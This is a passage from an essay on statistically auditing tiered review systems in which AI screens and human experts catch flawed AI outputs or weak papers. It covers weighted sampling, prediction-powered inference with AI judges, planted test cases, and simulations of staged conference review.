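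Anyone who publishes an audit should also state the denominator of its error rate, because even a low rate can mean many errors. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) cites a review of research on opioid policy in which GPT-4 excluded 41,742 of 43,480 articles. The estimated rate of false exclusions was 0.00, with an upper bound of 0.05. If that rate is a share of the excluded articles, up to 2,087 of them could be relevant, more than the 1,738 that GPT-4 kept. If it is a share of the relevant articles, GPT-4 missed at most one in 20, which would be excellent.

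### Reading more just below the cut

Auditors can usually do better than sampling purely at random, because they can use the screen's scores to estimate where the misses are. Suppose that 30 of the 40 missed flaws are among the 1,000 unread outputs with the highest scores, just below the cut, and the other 10 are among the remaining 8,497. The experts audit 150 outputs from each group.

They will find 4.5 flaws on average in the upper group and 0.2 in the lower one. Scaling up the total as if the 300 readings were one random sample would give an estimate of 148 misses, nearly four times too many. To correct this, each flaw found has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

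estimated misses = sum over groups of (outputs in the group ÷ outputs audited) × flaws found.

A flaw in the upper group counts as 1,000 ÷ 150, or 6.7, and one in the lower group as 8,497 ÷ 150, or 57. The estimate then averages 30 + 10 = 40, the correct total. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

| | 300 at random | 150 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding no flaws | 28% | under 1% |
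| Average estimate of misses | 40 | 40 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 35 | 27 |

The experts now almost always find something in an audit, but the standard error of the estimate falls by only about a quarter. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower group. In 84% of audits, the experts find nothing there and the estimate averages only 30. In the other 16%, a single find in that group adds 57 to the estimate.

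Tang and colleagues found smaller gains. In their method, experts read a random pilot sample first, then read more heavily in the high-scoring groups only if the pilot suggests this will help. In simulations where misses were strongly concentrated, the method reduced the typical error by about 4%. On the Duke data, it did worse than simple random sampling on most measures at two of the three follow-up times. A pilot of 75 charts contained only one to three missed cases on average, too few to show where the others were. Even with perfect knowledge of where the missed cases were, the best allocation would have reduced the variance by only 7% to 19%, compared with 41% for the even split in the running example.

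A pilot is more useful when misses are common. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of an AI model's labels on LinkedIn data. In a pilot of the first 350 records, readers who couldn't see the AI's labels found 62 misses and 8 false positives. Misses caused an estimated 91% of the resulting bias (90% interval 58% to 99%), so the second round of reading focused on records the AI had not flagged. When the researchers added a rule about location to the labelling, the pilot contained 28 misses and 12 false positives, and the second round covered both flagged and unflagged records.

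### Why part of the audit must stay random

If the experts in the running example used all 300 readings on the upper group, the standard error would fall to 8. But the estimate would average 30 whether the lower group held 10 flaws or 500. Weighting can't correct this, because it can't account for outputs that had no chance of selection. Tang and colleagues therefore require that every unread output have a known chance of selection above zero.

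New kinds of failure are also likely to be in the lower group, because screens that learn from past flaws give unfamiliar ones low scores. An audit guided by those scores tends to miss the same failures, so auditors should choose some outputs without using the scores.

The selection also has to be random in practice. Experts who receive a list of outputs may skip a dull one and open one that looks suspicious instead. When Tang and colleagues made missed cases slightly more likely to be checked than other charts in the same group (odds 1.2 times as high), the program looked worse than it was and the margins of error became less reliable. Accidental audits have similar problems. The papers that escaped AAAI's early rejection in 2021 were weaker than average.

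*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible version of weighted sampling. After each expert answer, a model updates its predictions, and the expert is more likely to read an output the model is unsure about next. Every remaining output keeps some chance of selection, and the weights keep the estimate unbiased. On eight datasets, the method usually beat an earlier one that had to decide on each item in a fixed order, but simpler methods, including uniform sampling, were sometimes better.

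### Combining AI judgments with a few expert ones

An AI judge could read all 9,497 unread outputs for very little money. If it recognised 36 of the 40 flawed ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the sound ones, or 95, it would report 131 flaws instead of 40. Recognising 36 is a generous assumption, since AI judges tend to share each other's mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example with a lower rate of false flags. If one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and the AI wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half of the violations it reports are false.

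The AI's count is biased, and a small expert sample gives a noisy estimate. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. The AI judges every output, experts judge a random sample, and the estimated share of flawed outputs is

E + λ × (A − a),

where E is the share the experts found flawed in the sample, A is the share the AI flagged in the whole pile, and a is the share it flagged in the sample. If the AI flagged relatively more outputs in the sample than in the pile, the sample probably contains more than its share of flaws, and the formula lowers the estimate. The AI's general tendency to flag too much cancels out, because it affects A and a equally. The weight λ controls how much the AI's judgments count. The original method set it at 1, and a later version chooses the value that minimises the error.

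In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) gives a formula for the number of expert readings that the combination is worth:

effective readings = n ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − n ÷ N)),

where n is the number of expert readings, N is the number of outputs in the pile, and ρ is the correlation between the AI's judgments and the experts'. When flaws are rare, ρ² is roughly the share of the AI's flags that are right multiplied by the share of flaws it catches.

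| AI judge, catching 90% of the flaws | Share of its flags that are right | ρ² | Value of 300 expert readings | Standard error, in misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 300 | 35 |
| Wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs | 27% | 0.24 | 390 | 31 |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% of sound outputs | 79% | 0.71 | 960 | 20 |

False alarms can remove most of a judge's benefit to the audit, even though the audit's purpose is to count misses. A judge that catches 90% of flaws and is right about 99% of sound outputs barely improves the estimate. With λ fixed at 1, it would raise the standard error from 35 to about 55. Arawjo recommends using a judge if ρ² is at least 0.4 and dropping it if ρ² is below 0.2. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb, that the percentage reduction in expert labels needed is roughly equal to ρ².

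Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. They found larger savings in their experiments only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. In the running example, 99.6% of the unread outputs are sound, so a judge must be right more than 99.6% of the time to save more than half of the expert readings.

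### When the combined estimate goes wrong

The calculations above assume that the organisation knows ρ and the best λ, but it has to estimate them from the expert sample, which contains only one or two flaws in 300 readings. Wu and colleagues report that with few expert labels, their basic formula sometimes underestimated the variance and made the confidence intervals too narrow, so they added a correction. Arawjo's advice to collect at least 30 expert labels suits ordinary quality scores, but 30 random readings from the unread pile would contain no flaws 88% of the time.

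The expert labels must also not have been used to adjust the AI judge. If someone changed the judge's instructions after looking at those labels, the judge will do better on the sample than on the rest of the outputs, and the correction will be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the resulting confidence intervals are too narrow.

Another shortcut is to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. In the running example, the judge catches 90% of flaws, wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs, and flags 1.38% of the pile overall. The estimated share of flawed outputs is therefore (1.38% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%). The judge misses 10% of these, which gives the correct figure of 40 misses. If an older batch had put the false-alarm rate at 0.5%, the same calculation would give 93 misses.

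Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure in real data. On a set of biology questions, one AI judge could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones when they came from Google's Gemma 3, but did considerably better with answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Applying the same correction to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. An organisation that changes its AI systems therefore needs new expert labels, even if it keeps the same judge.

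Comparisons based on an AI judge need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, agreement was high by the usual standard (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect), but comparisons based on the judge alone found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. More AI judging can't replace the expert labels either. Wang argues that a situation with a well-calibrated model can look identical to one without, to anyone who sees only the models' outputs. That is a worst case, but nobody can rule it out without expert labels.

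### Planting known cases

An organisation can also plant outputs that it knows to be flawed and count how many the screen flags. If the screen flags 80 of 100, its estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%. This estimate is much more precise than the one from the random audit of 300, and it requires little expert reading because the answers are already known. Planted outputs can also be used to test the experts. If the experts pass two of 20 planted outputs, their estimated miss rate is 10%, which an audit by the same experts would not reveal.

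However, the result applies only to the kinds of flaw someone thought to plant. Suppose 120 of the 200 natural flaws are of familiar kinds, and the screen catches 114 of these (95%) but only 46 of the other 80. A test using only familiar flaws would give a miss rate of 5%, although the true rate is 20%.

A screen's measured performance can depend heavily on the choice of cases. To keep rare valid proofs, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, let their screen for AI proofs reject at most 5% of the valid ones, then measured how many invalid ones it removed. One AI component proposes possible errors in a proof, and another checks whether each is real and serious. On problems with known solutions, the best version removed 90% of the invalid proofs for a set of competition problems but only 62% for a set of research-level ones.

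The 5% limit also depends on the test problems. Nie and colleagues chose the screen's threshold using proofs they already knew to be valid or invalid. For new problems, they suggest setting it with a small labelled sample or with similar problems. But a screen that wrongly rejects 5% of valid competition proofs could reject a much larger share of valid proofs of a new theorem.

Researchers who search the scientific literature use real cases in a similar way. Moghaddam and Alipour recommend listing some studies that the search must find and treating a search that misses any of them as a failure. Somebody has already found these studies, so they are probably easier to find than the rest. A miss is therefore strong evidence of a problem, while a perfect result is only weak evidence that the search is complete.

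### Incidents, later checks and appeals

An organisation discovers some missed flaws when a released output causes harm. If 4 of the 40 missed flaws cause harm within a year and someone traces the harm back to them, the organisation will know of 4 misses among 164 known flaws, or 2.4%, although the true miss rate is 20%. Incident counts also depend on how many people use the outputs and how carefully they report problems, so a rise may not mean that the screen has become worse. Incidents are most useful for revealing the worst flaws, which people are more likely to notice, and new kinds of failure to plant in later tests.

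A better screen can also recheck old outputs. Nie and colleagues ran theirs on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in each that OpenAI's internal models had missed. This is good evidence that the earlier checks missed errors, but the sample was too small to estimate how often, and it wasn't random. A mistake also need not invalidate a paper's main result.

When a screen selects good work, the people it rejects can appeal. Suppose a journal rejects 1,000 papers, 30 of which deserved to pass, and authors appeal 40% of those 30 rejections and 10% of the others. The journal will receive 109 appeals, 12 of them justified. Counting successful appeals would reveal fewer than half of the journal's 30 mistakes. But applying the 11% success rate to all rejections would give an estimate of 110 mistakes, nearly four times the true number. Appeals also favour authors who have the confidence and time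 to argue.

Appeals do little to reveal what a safety screen misses. Someone whose output the screen blocks may appeal, which can expose a false alarm, but nobody has a reason to appeal when the screen lets their flawed output through.

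## Estimating what a whole tiered system misses

An audit measures a system that is already running. To compare designs before building one, an organisation can simulate them, using readers who make errors of a realistic size. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference like NeurIPS to test their proposal that authors' peers should rank papers from short summaries.

### Quality plus noise

In their model, each paper has a quality drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1. Every judgment of a paper equals its quality plus a fresh random error with variance v. If two committees each average k reviews per paper, their averages correlate at

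1 ÷ (1 + v ÷ k).

The scores of the two 2014 NeurIPS committees had a correlation of 0.55. With three reviews per paper, that implies v = 2.45, so the variance of a reviewer's error is about two and a half times the variance of quality. One review then correlates with quality at 1 ÷ √(1 + 2.45), or 0.54, which is the lower of the two values used earlier in the bell-curve model.

With this much noise, a second set of simulated reviewers accepts about half of the papers the first set accepted, which is about the same overlap as between the real committees.

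The amount of noise, v, is itself uncertain. The 2014 papers had about 3.6 reviews each, which would raise v to 2.9, while Cortes and Lawrence's own analysis puts it near 1. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) fits the model to early ratings for ICLR 2027 and gets 4.21. The correlation between one review and quality could therefore be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.71.

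### Twenty quick rankings, then three full reviews

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 submissions. In the proposed design, an AI gate reads each paper in full and returns 200 of them to their authors. One author of each submission serves as a reader. These readers rank summaries in sets of ten, spending six minutes on each summary, and every remaining paper appears in twenty sets. The 300 papers with the best average ranks each get three full reviews of two hours each. The conference then combines the rankings with the reviews and accepts 245 papers.

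The rankings take 1,600 hours and the reviews 1,800, or 3.4 expert hours per submission. Giving every paper three full reviews takes 6.

| Quality tier | Accepted, three reviews for all | Accepted, staged design | Staged: cut by the AI gate | Staged: cut after the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 98% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.5–3% | 90% | 99% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 3–10% | 74% | 95.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
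| 10–25% | 51% | 68.5% | 5.5% | 14.8% |
| 25–50% | 26% | 18% | 11.6% | 57.7% |
| Bottom half | 5% | 0.3% | 32.1% | 66.6% |

These percentages imply that the staged design loses about 51 of the best 250 papers: 10 at the gate, 23 after the rankings and 18 after full review. Giving every paper three reviews would lose about 94. Of the staged design's 51 losses, 47 come from the 10–25% tier, where papers differ least from the ones that replace them.

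The gain comes from averaging. In the model, the average of three judgments correlates with quality at 0.74 and the average of twenty at 0.94. Twenty rankings take two hours per paper, and three full reviews take six. A conference that relied on full reviews alone would need about fifteen per paper, or 30 hours, to accept papers in the 3–10% tier as often as the staged design does.

All of this depends on the untested assumption that people can judge a paper as well from a summary as from the full text. The best evidence that peers can rank each other's work comes from ALMA, a radio observatory where applicants for telescope time rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. Their rankings of the same proposal varied about as much as panel members' rankings did before discussion (2.63 places compared with 2.59). However, these applicants read whole proposals, so this doesn't show how well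 people can judge a paper from a summary.

### If the readers are worse than assumed

Arbuzov and colleagues reran the simulation with noisier judgments. The multiples in the table apply to the variance of the errors.

| Condition | 3–10% tier accepted | Top 0.5% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Staged design as assumed | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| Summary rankings three times as noisy | 85.8% | 99.8% |
| All human judgments twice as noisy | 90.0% | 99.8% |
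| All human judgments six times as noisy | 74.2% | 98.2% |
| AI gate eight times as noisy | 87.6% | 93.4% |
| Readers of a paper share some of their error | 81.5% | 99.7% |
| Three reviews for all | 74% | 98% |

The design would outperform giving every paper three reviews unless all the human judgments were at least about six times as noisy as a NeurIPS review.

A poor gate is more dangerous because it judges each paper only once and nobody rechecks the papers it cuts. At eight times the noise, the design loses 6.6% of the very best papers, compared with 2% under the usual process. Arbuzov and colleagues would therefore include in the rankings a random 5% of the papers the gate cuts. At NeurIPS's scale, that is about 300 papers and 600 expert hours. About 19 of the 300 would belong above the acceptance line if the gate wrongly cut one in twenty of all the papers that belong there, and about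 38 would if it cut one in ten.

Shared error reduces the design's main advantage the most. The NeurIPS correlation of 0.55 would also fit reviewers who make smaller individual errors but share an error with everyone else reading the paper that year. Averaging can't remove the shared error, so the average of twenty rankings would correlate with quality at about 0.81 instead of 0.94. The design's lead in the 3–10% tier would shrink from 21.5 percentage points to 7.5.

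Much of the benefit of the twenty human rankings seems to come from having many different people, so twenty calls to AI models may not be an adequate replacement. In Kohli's test of AI judges, no number of models gave more information than about 2.6 independent ones would. If the same limit applied here, the combined AI rankings would correlate with quality at no more than about 0.72, however many were used, which is slightly less than for three human reviews. This is a rough calculation, since Kohli's judges classified sentences instead of ranking papers.

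The simulation defines quality as whatever readers agree on, so if all reviewers like polished writing, polish counts as part of quality. To see what this could hide, Arbuzov and colleagues gave each paper a separate presentation effect with half the variance of quality. When every paper got three reviews, this made the conference less accurate but more consistent. The share of 3–10% papers accepted fell from 75% to 66%, while the overlap between two runs of the conference rose from 50% to 56%. The staged design's results hardly changed, but only because the researchers assumed that a fixed template for summaries removes the effect of presentation.

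The model also leaves out gaming. A reader whose own paper is competing has a reason to rank the others low, and an author can oversell a paper in its summary. The full reviews are meant to catch overselling, but the simulation doesn't test whether they do.

With ICLR 2027's noisier ratings, the design accepts 76% of the best quarter of papers, compared with 57% when every paper gets three reviews. This 19-point lead is about the same as before. The later paper allows three hours for a full review, so the design takes 4.3 hours per submission, compared with nine for three reviews.

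The ICLR analysis also shows how an institution can waste the information its reviewers provide. In the simulation, the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027. Noisier reviews caused only 0.7 points of the fall. The rest came from fewer reviews per paper and from replacing a six-level rating scale with a four-level one. With three reviews on four levels, about a fifth of the papers tied at the acceptance line. Restoring the 2026 number of reviews would take about 50 working years and recover less than half of the loss, so a finer scale looks like a much more efficient fix.

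A shorter version of the staged design takes 2.0 hours per submission and accepts 63% of the best quarter, the same share as giving every submission three reviews. If the human judgments are twice as noisy as assumed, that falls to 56%, while the 3.4-hour design falls from 81% to 75%. An organisation that doesn't know how reliable its readers are should allow some extra time per submission.

### Limits on who may submit

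Arbuzov and colleagues used the same model to test limits on submissions. ICLR's cap of 20 papers and CVPR's cap of 25 affect almost nobody, so they simulated a much stricter cap, under which lead authors submit only the two papers they rate highest. They also tested ICLR's limit of one paper without a qualified reviewer, which the table calls the new-author rule. A stricter rule requires at least one author to have had a paper accepted before.

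| Limit | Papers submitted | Expert hours per paper written | Best 3% accepted | Newest authors' share of blocked papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.0 | 91% | – |
| ICLR's new-author rule | 96% | 5.8 | 89% | 76% |
| Past acceptance required | 90% | 5.4 | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 76% | 4.5 | 89% | 29% |
| Staged design, no limit | 100% | 3.4 | 99% | – |

None of the limits improves selection, because the conference still fills its places using three noisy reviews. Past acceptance is a poor guide to ability in the model because it depended on the same kind of noisy reviews. Authors with an accepted paper are better than the rest by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The newest authors make up 29% of the pool but lead about 70% of the papers that the past-acceptance rules block.

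The strict cap is the only limit that saves much time. The papers it removes are also weaker on average, but that depends on the assumption that authors judge their own work with less than half as much noise as a reviewer. Even then, the cap excludes 6% of the best papers before anyone reads them.

The simulation probably makes the past-acceptance rules look worse than they are, because it assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else. At the real ICLR, papers from author teams without a qualified reviewer were perhaps two-fifths as likely as usual to be accepted. If the blocked papers really are weaker, ICLR's rule loses fewer good ones than the simulation suggests. It would still save little time, because by ICLR's own counts it could block at most about 8% of submissions.

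### An estimate for the running example

A similar calculation can show how many dangerous or flawed AI outputs a tiered system would miss. The following estimate is our own and combines measurements from different settings. In the running example, experts can read about 500 of 10,000 outputs a week, and 200 of the outputs are flawed. The share of flaws caught is the earlier product of two rates, with a middle term added for flagged outputs that the experts have no time to read:

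screen's catch rate × share of flagged outputs read × experts' catch rate on the outputs they read.

The middle term is 1 as long as the experts can read everything the screen flags.

Estimates of the screen's catch rate vary widely. AIPR, the commercial system that scores manuscripts, gave a random accepted paper a higher score than a random rejected one 87% of the time. If scores for sound and flawed outputs follow bell curves, a screen that separates them equally well and flags 5% of outputs will catch 45% of the flaws. To catch 80%, as in the running example, the screen would need to score a random sound output above a random flawed one 97% of the time. AIPR's 87% might be higher if measured against a less noisy standard than conference decisions, but flaws in AI outputs may also be harder to detect than weaknesses in papers.

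The AI that read full articles in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* kept 89% of the relevant ones. This is a favourable value to use in an estimate, because the task was probably easier. It had written criteria, and nobody was trying to disguise relevant articles.

The records from grants and conferences transfer less well. The correlation of 0.78 that Martin and colleagues found at NIH would imply a catch rate of 64%, but three specialists had read each application. Based on the 2.9% error rate that Leyton-Brown and colleagues measured, AAAI's early rejection lost only an estimated 5% to 15% of good papers, but it advanced 63% of submissions, compared with 5% for the screen in the running example.

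Medical literature reviews offer some direct measurements of how much experts miss. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) cites a randomised trial in which one person screening abstracts found 86.6% of the relevant studies and two people found 97.5%. It also cites a review of several comparisons in which a single screener missed a median of 5%, with a range from 0 to 58%. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* reports a loss of 9% across a large and varied set of reviews. The running example's 90% is therefore realistic for a trained person applying clear criteria. Subtle flaws in code or proofs may be much harder to recognise, so the cautious case uses 70%, which is based on judgment rather than measurement.

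The favourable case combines the 89% with the 1% false-alarm rate of Anthropic's self-assessment screen. This combination is generous, because a screen that catches more usually raises more false alarms. The screen in this case flags so few outputs that a second expert has time to read everything the first expert clears.

| | Cautious | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen's catch rate | 45% | 80% | 89% |
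| Experts' catch rate | 70% | 90% | 97.5% (two experts) |
| Share of flaws caught | 32% | 72% | 87% |
| Flawed outputs caught, of 200 | 63 | 144 | 174 |
| Missed by the screen | 110 | 40 | 22 |
| Missed by the experts | 27 | 16 | 4 |
| Total missed | 137 | 56 | 26 |
| Expert hours, at one hour per reading | 500 | 503 | 398 |

The evidence is consistent with a system catching anywhere from a third to nearly nine-tenths of the flaws. Without an audit, an organisation would have little idea where in that range its own system falls. Even in the cautious case, the system is worth having, because the same experts reading 500 randomly chosen outputs would catch only 7 flaws instead of 63. In all three cases, the screen accounts for at least 70% of the misses.

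These figures apply to flaws that nobody has tried to hide. The measurements behind them don't support an estimate for outputs designed to fool the screen.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one thing at a time. Its cost figures come from the earlier comparison of screens A and B, so four of the 200 flaws would each do $1 million of damage and each of the others would do $1,000.

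| Change | Flawed outputs missed | Weekly cost of the misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 of 200 | $1.2 million |
| Twice as many outputs, same expert hours | 256 of 400 | $5.4 million |
| Screen misses 40% instead of 20% | 92 of 200 | $1.9 million |
| Experts miss 20% instead of 10% | 72 of 200 | $1.5 million |
| Screen misses 60% of severe flaws | 57 of 200 | $2.6 million |
| Second screen's scores averaged in, independent errors | 25 of 200 | $0.5 million |
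| Second screen's scores averaged in, errors correlated at 0.39 | 36 of 200 | $0.8 million |

Volume matters most. As in the earlier tenfold example, experts who read a random part of the flagged outputs still catch only 144 flaws. If they read the highest-scoring flagged outputs first, they would catch about 236 and miss 164 under the bell-curve model. A screen that gives a score is much more useful than one that gives only a yes or no, especially when the experts are overloaded.

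Raising the screen's catch rate by one percentage point would catch 1.8 more flawed outputs a week, about the same as the 1.6 gained by raising the experts' catch rate by one point. The screen still deserves more attention because it has more room to improve and its catch rate is less certain. Using the cautious estimate of the screen's catch rate alone would raise the number of missed flawed outputs to 119, compared with 88 if only the experts' estimate were changed.

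As with screen A, weakness on severe flaws hardly shows in the number of misses, but here it more than doubles their cost.

The effect of shared errors depends on how the organisation combines its checks. In the last two rows, the organisation averages the scores of two equally good screens and sends the top 5% of outputs to experts. This removes more than half of the misses if the screens' errors are independent, and about a third if they correlate at 0.39, as the AI judges' errors did in Kohli's test. If the screens gave only yes-or-no answers, the second would add nothing within the same budget, because experts who first read the outputs that both screens flagged, and then as many of the others as they had time for, would still catch about 144.

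Errors shared by the screen and the experts do less harm. Suppose the experts catch 90% of all flaws but tend to overlook the same ones as the screen, with a correlation of 0.39. They would catch more than 90% of the flaws in the outputs they receive, because many of the flaws they would overlook never reach them. The total missed would fall from 56 to 47. But they would catch less than 90% of the flaws in the unread outputs, so an audit of those outputs would make the screen look better than it is.

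### Where to spend another 100 readings

Suppose experts can do 100 more readings a week. In the middle case, they already read every flagged output, so the organisation could lower the screen's threshold and have them read the next 100. It could also ask for second opinions on the 359 outputs that experts have cleared, or audit 100 randomly chosen unflagged outputs.

| Use of 100 extra readings | Flaws caught, middle case | Flaws caught when half the flagged outputs go unread |
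|---|---|---|
| Next outputs in the screen's order, or unread flagged ones | 5 | 29 |
| Second opinions on cleared outputs, chosen at random | 4 | 4 |
| Second opinions on cleared outputs with the highest scores | Up to 11 | Up to 11 |
| Random audit of unflagged outputs | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If flagged outputs are going unread, no other use of the time comes close to reading those first.

Once the experts have read every flagged output, the best option may be to get a second opinion on the cleared outputs that the screen scored highest. Under the bell-curve model, 12 of the 16 flawed outputs that experts wrongly clear are among the 100 cleared outputs with the highest screen scores, and a second expert would recognise 11 of those. The real number is probably lower, because experts are more likely to miss subtle flaws, which the screen would also tend to score lower. Rechecking cleared outputs at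 random is slightly worse than lowering the screen's threshold, because about 6% of the outputs just below the threshold are flawed, compared with 4.5% of the cleared ones.

Second opinions also catch fewer flaws when experts tend to miss the same ones. In the trial that Affengruber and colleagues cite, one screener missed 13.4% of relevant studies and a pair missed 2.5%. If a pair keeps every study that either member would keep, it would have missed 1.8% had the two screeners' errors been independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.06 between the two screeners' misses, far lower than between AI judges. If experts' misses correlated at 0.39, the second opinions would catch about 2 flaws when assigned at random and 7 when assigned by score.

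The second expert shouldn't see the first one's verdict, so that their errors stay independent. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated what happens when ICLR reviewers change their ratings after seeing the other reviews. In the simulation with 2025 data, the correlation between two reviews of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that should have been selected fell from 61% to 58%. The simulation gave reviewers no new information about the papers, so a real discussion could do better if someone pointed out an error.

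A weekly audit of 100 outputs finds no flaws in about two weeks out of three. It is useful because it can reveal failures that the ordinary records don't show, such as the faulty update in the earlier example, after which the organisation caught 54 fewer flaws each week. Over the ten weeks after such an update, experts would expect to find about 9 flaws in the unread pile instead of 4. That difference is noisy, but it would be a reason to look more closely.

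Using the 100 readings for audits instead of for the outputs just below the cut catches about 5 fewer flaws a week, or about 250 a year. The audits make up for this if they shorten failures of that size by a total of about five weeks a year. An organisation that changes its AI systems or its screen every few months could easily have five weeks of undetected failure a year, while one with a stable system might do better with a smaller audit.
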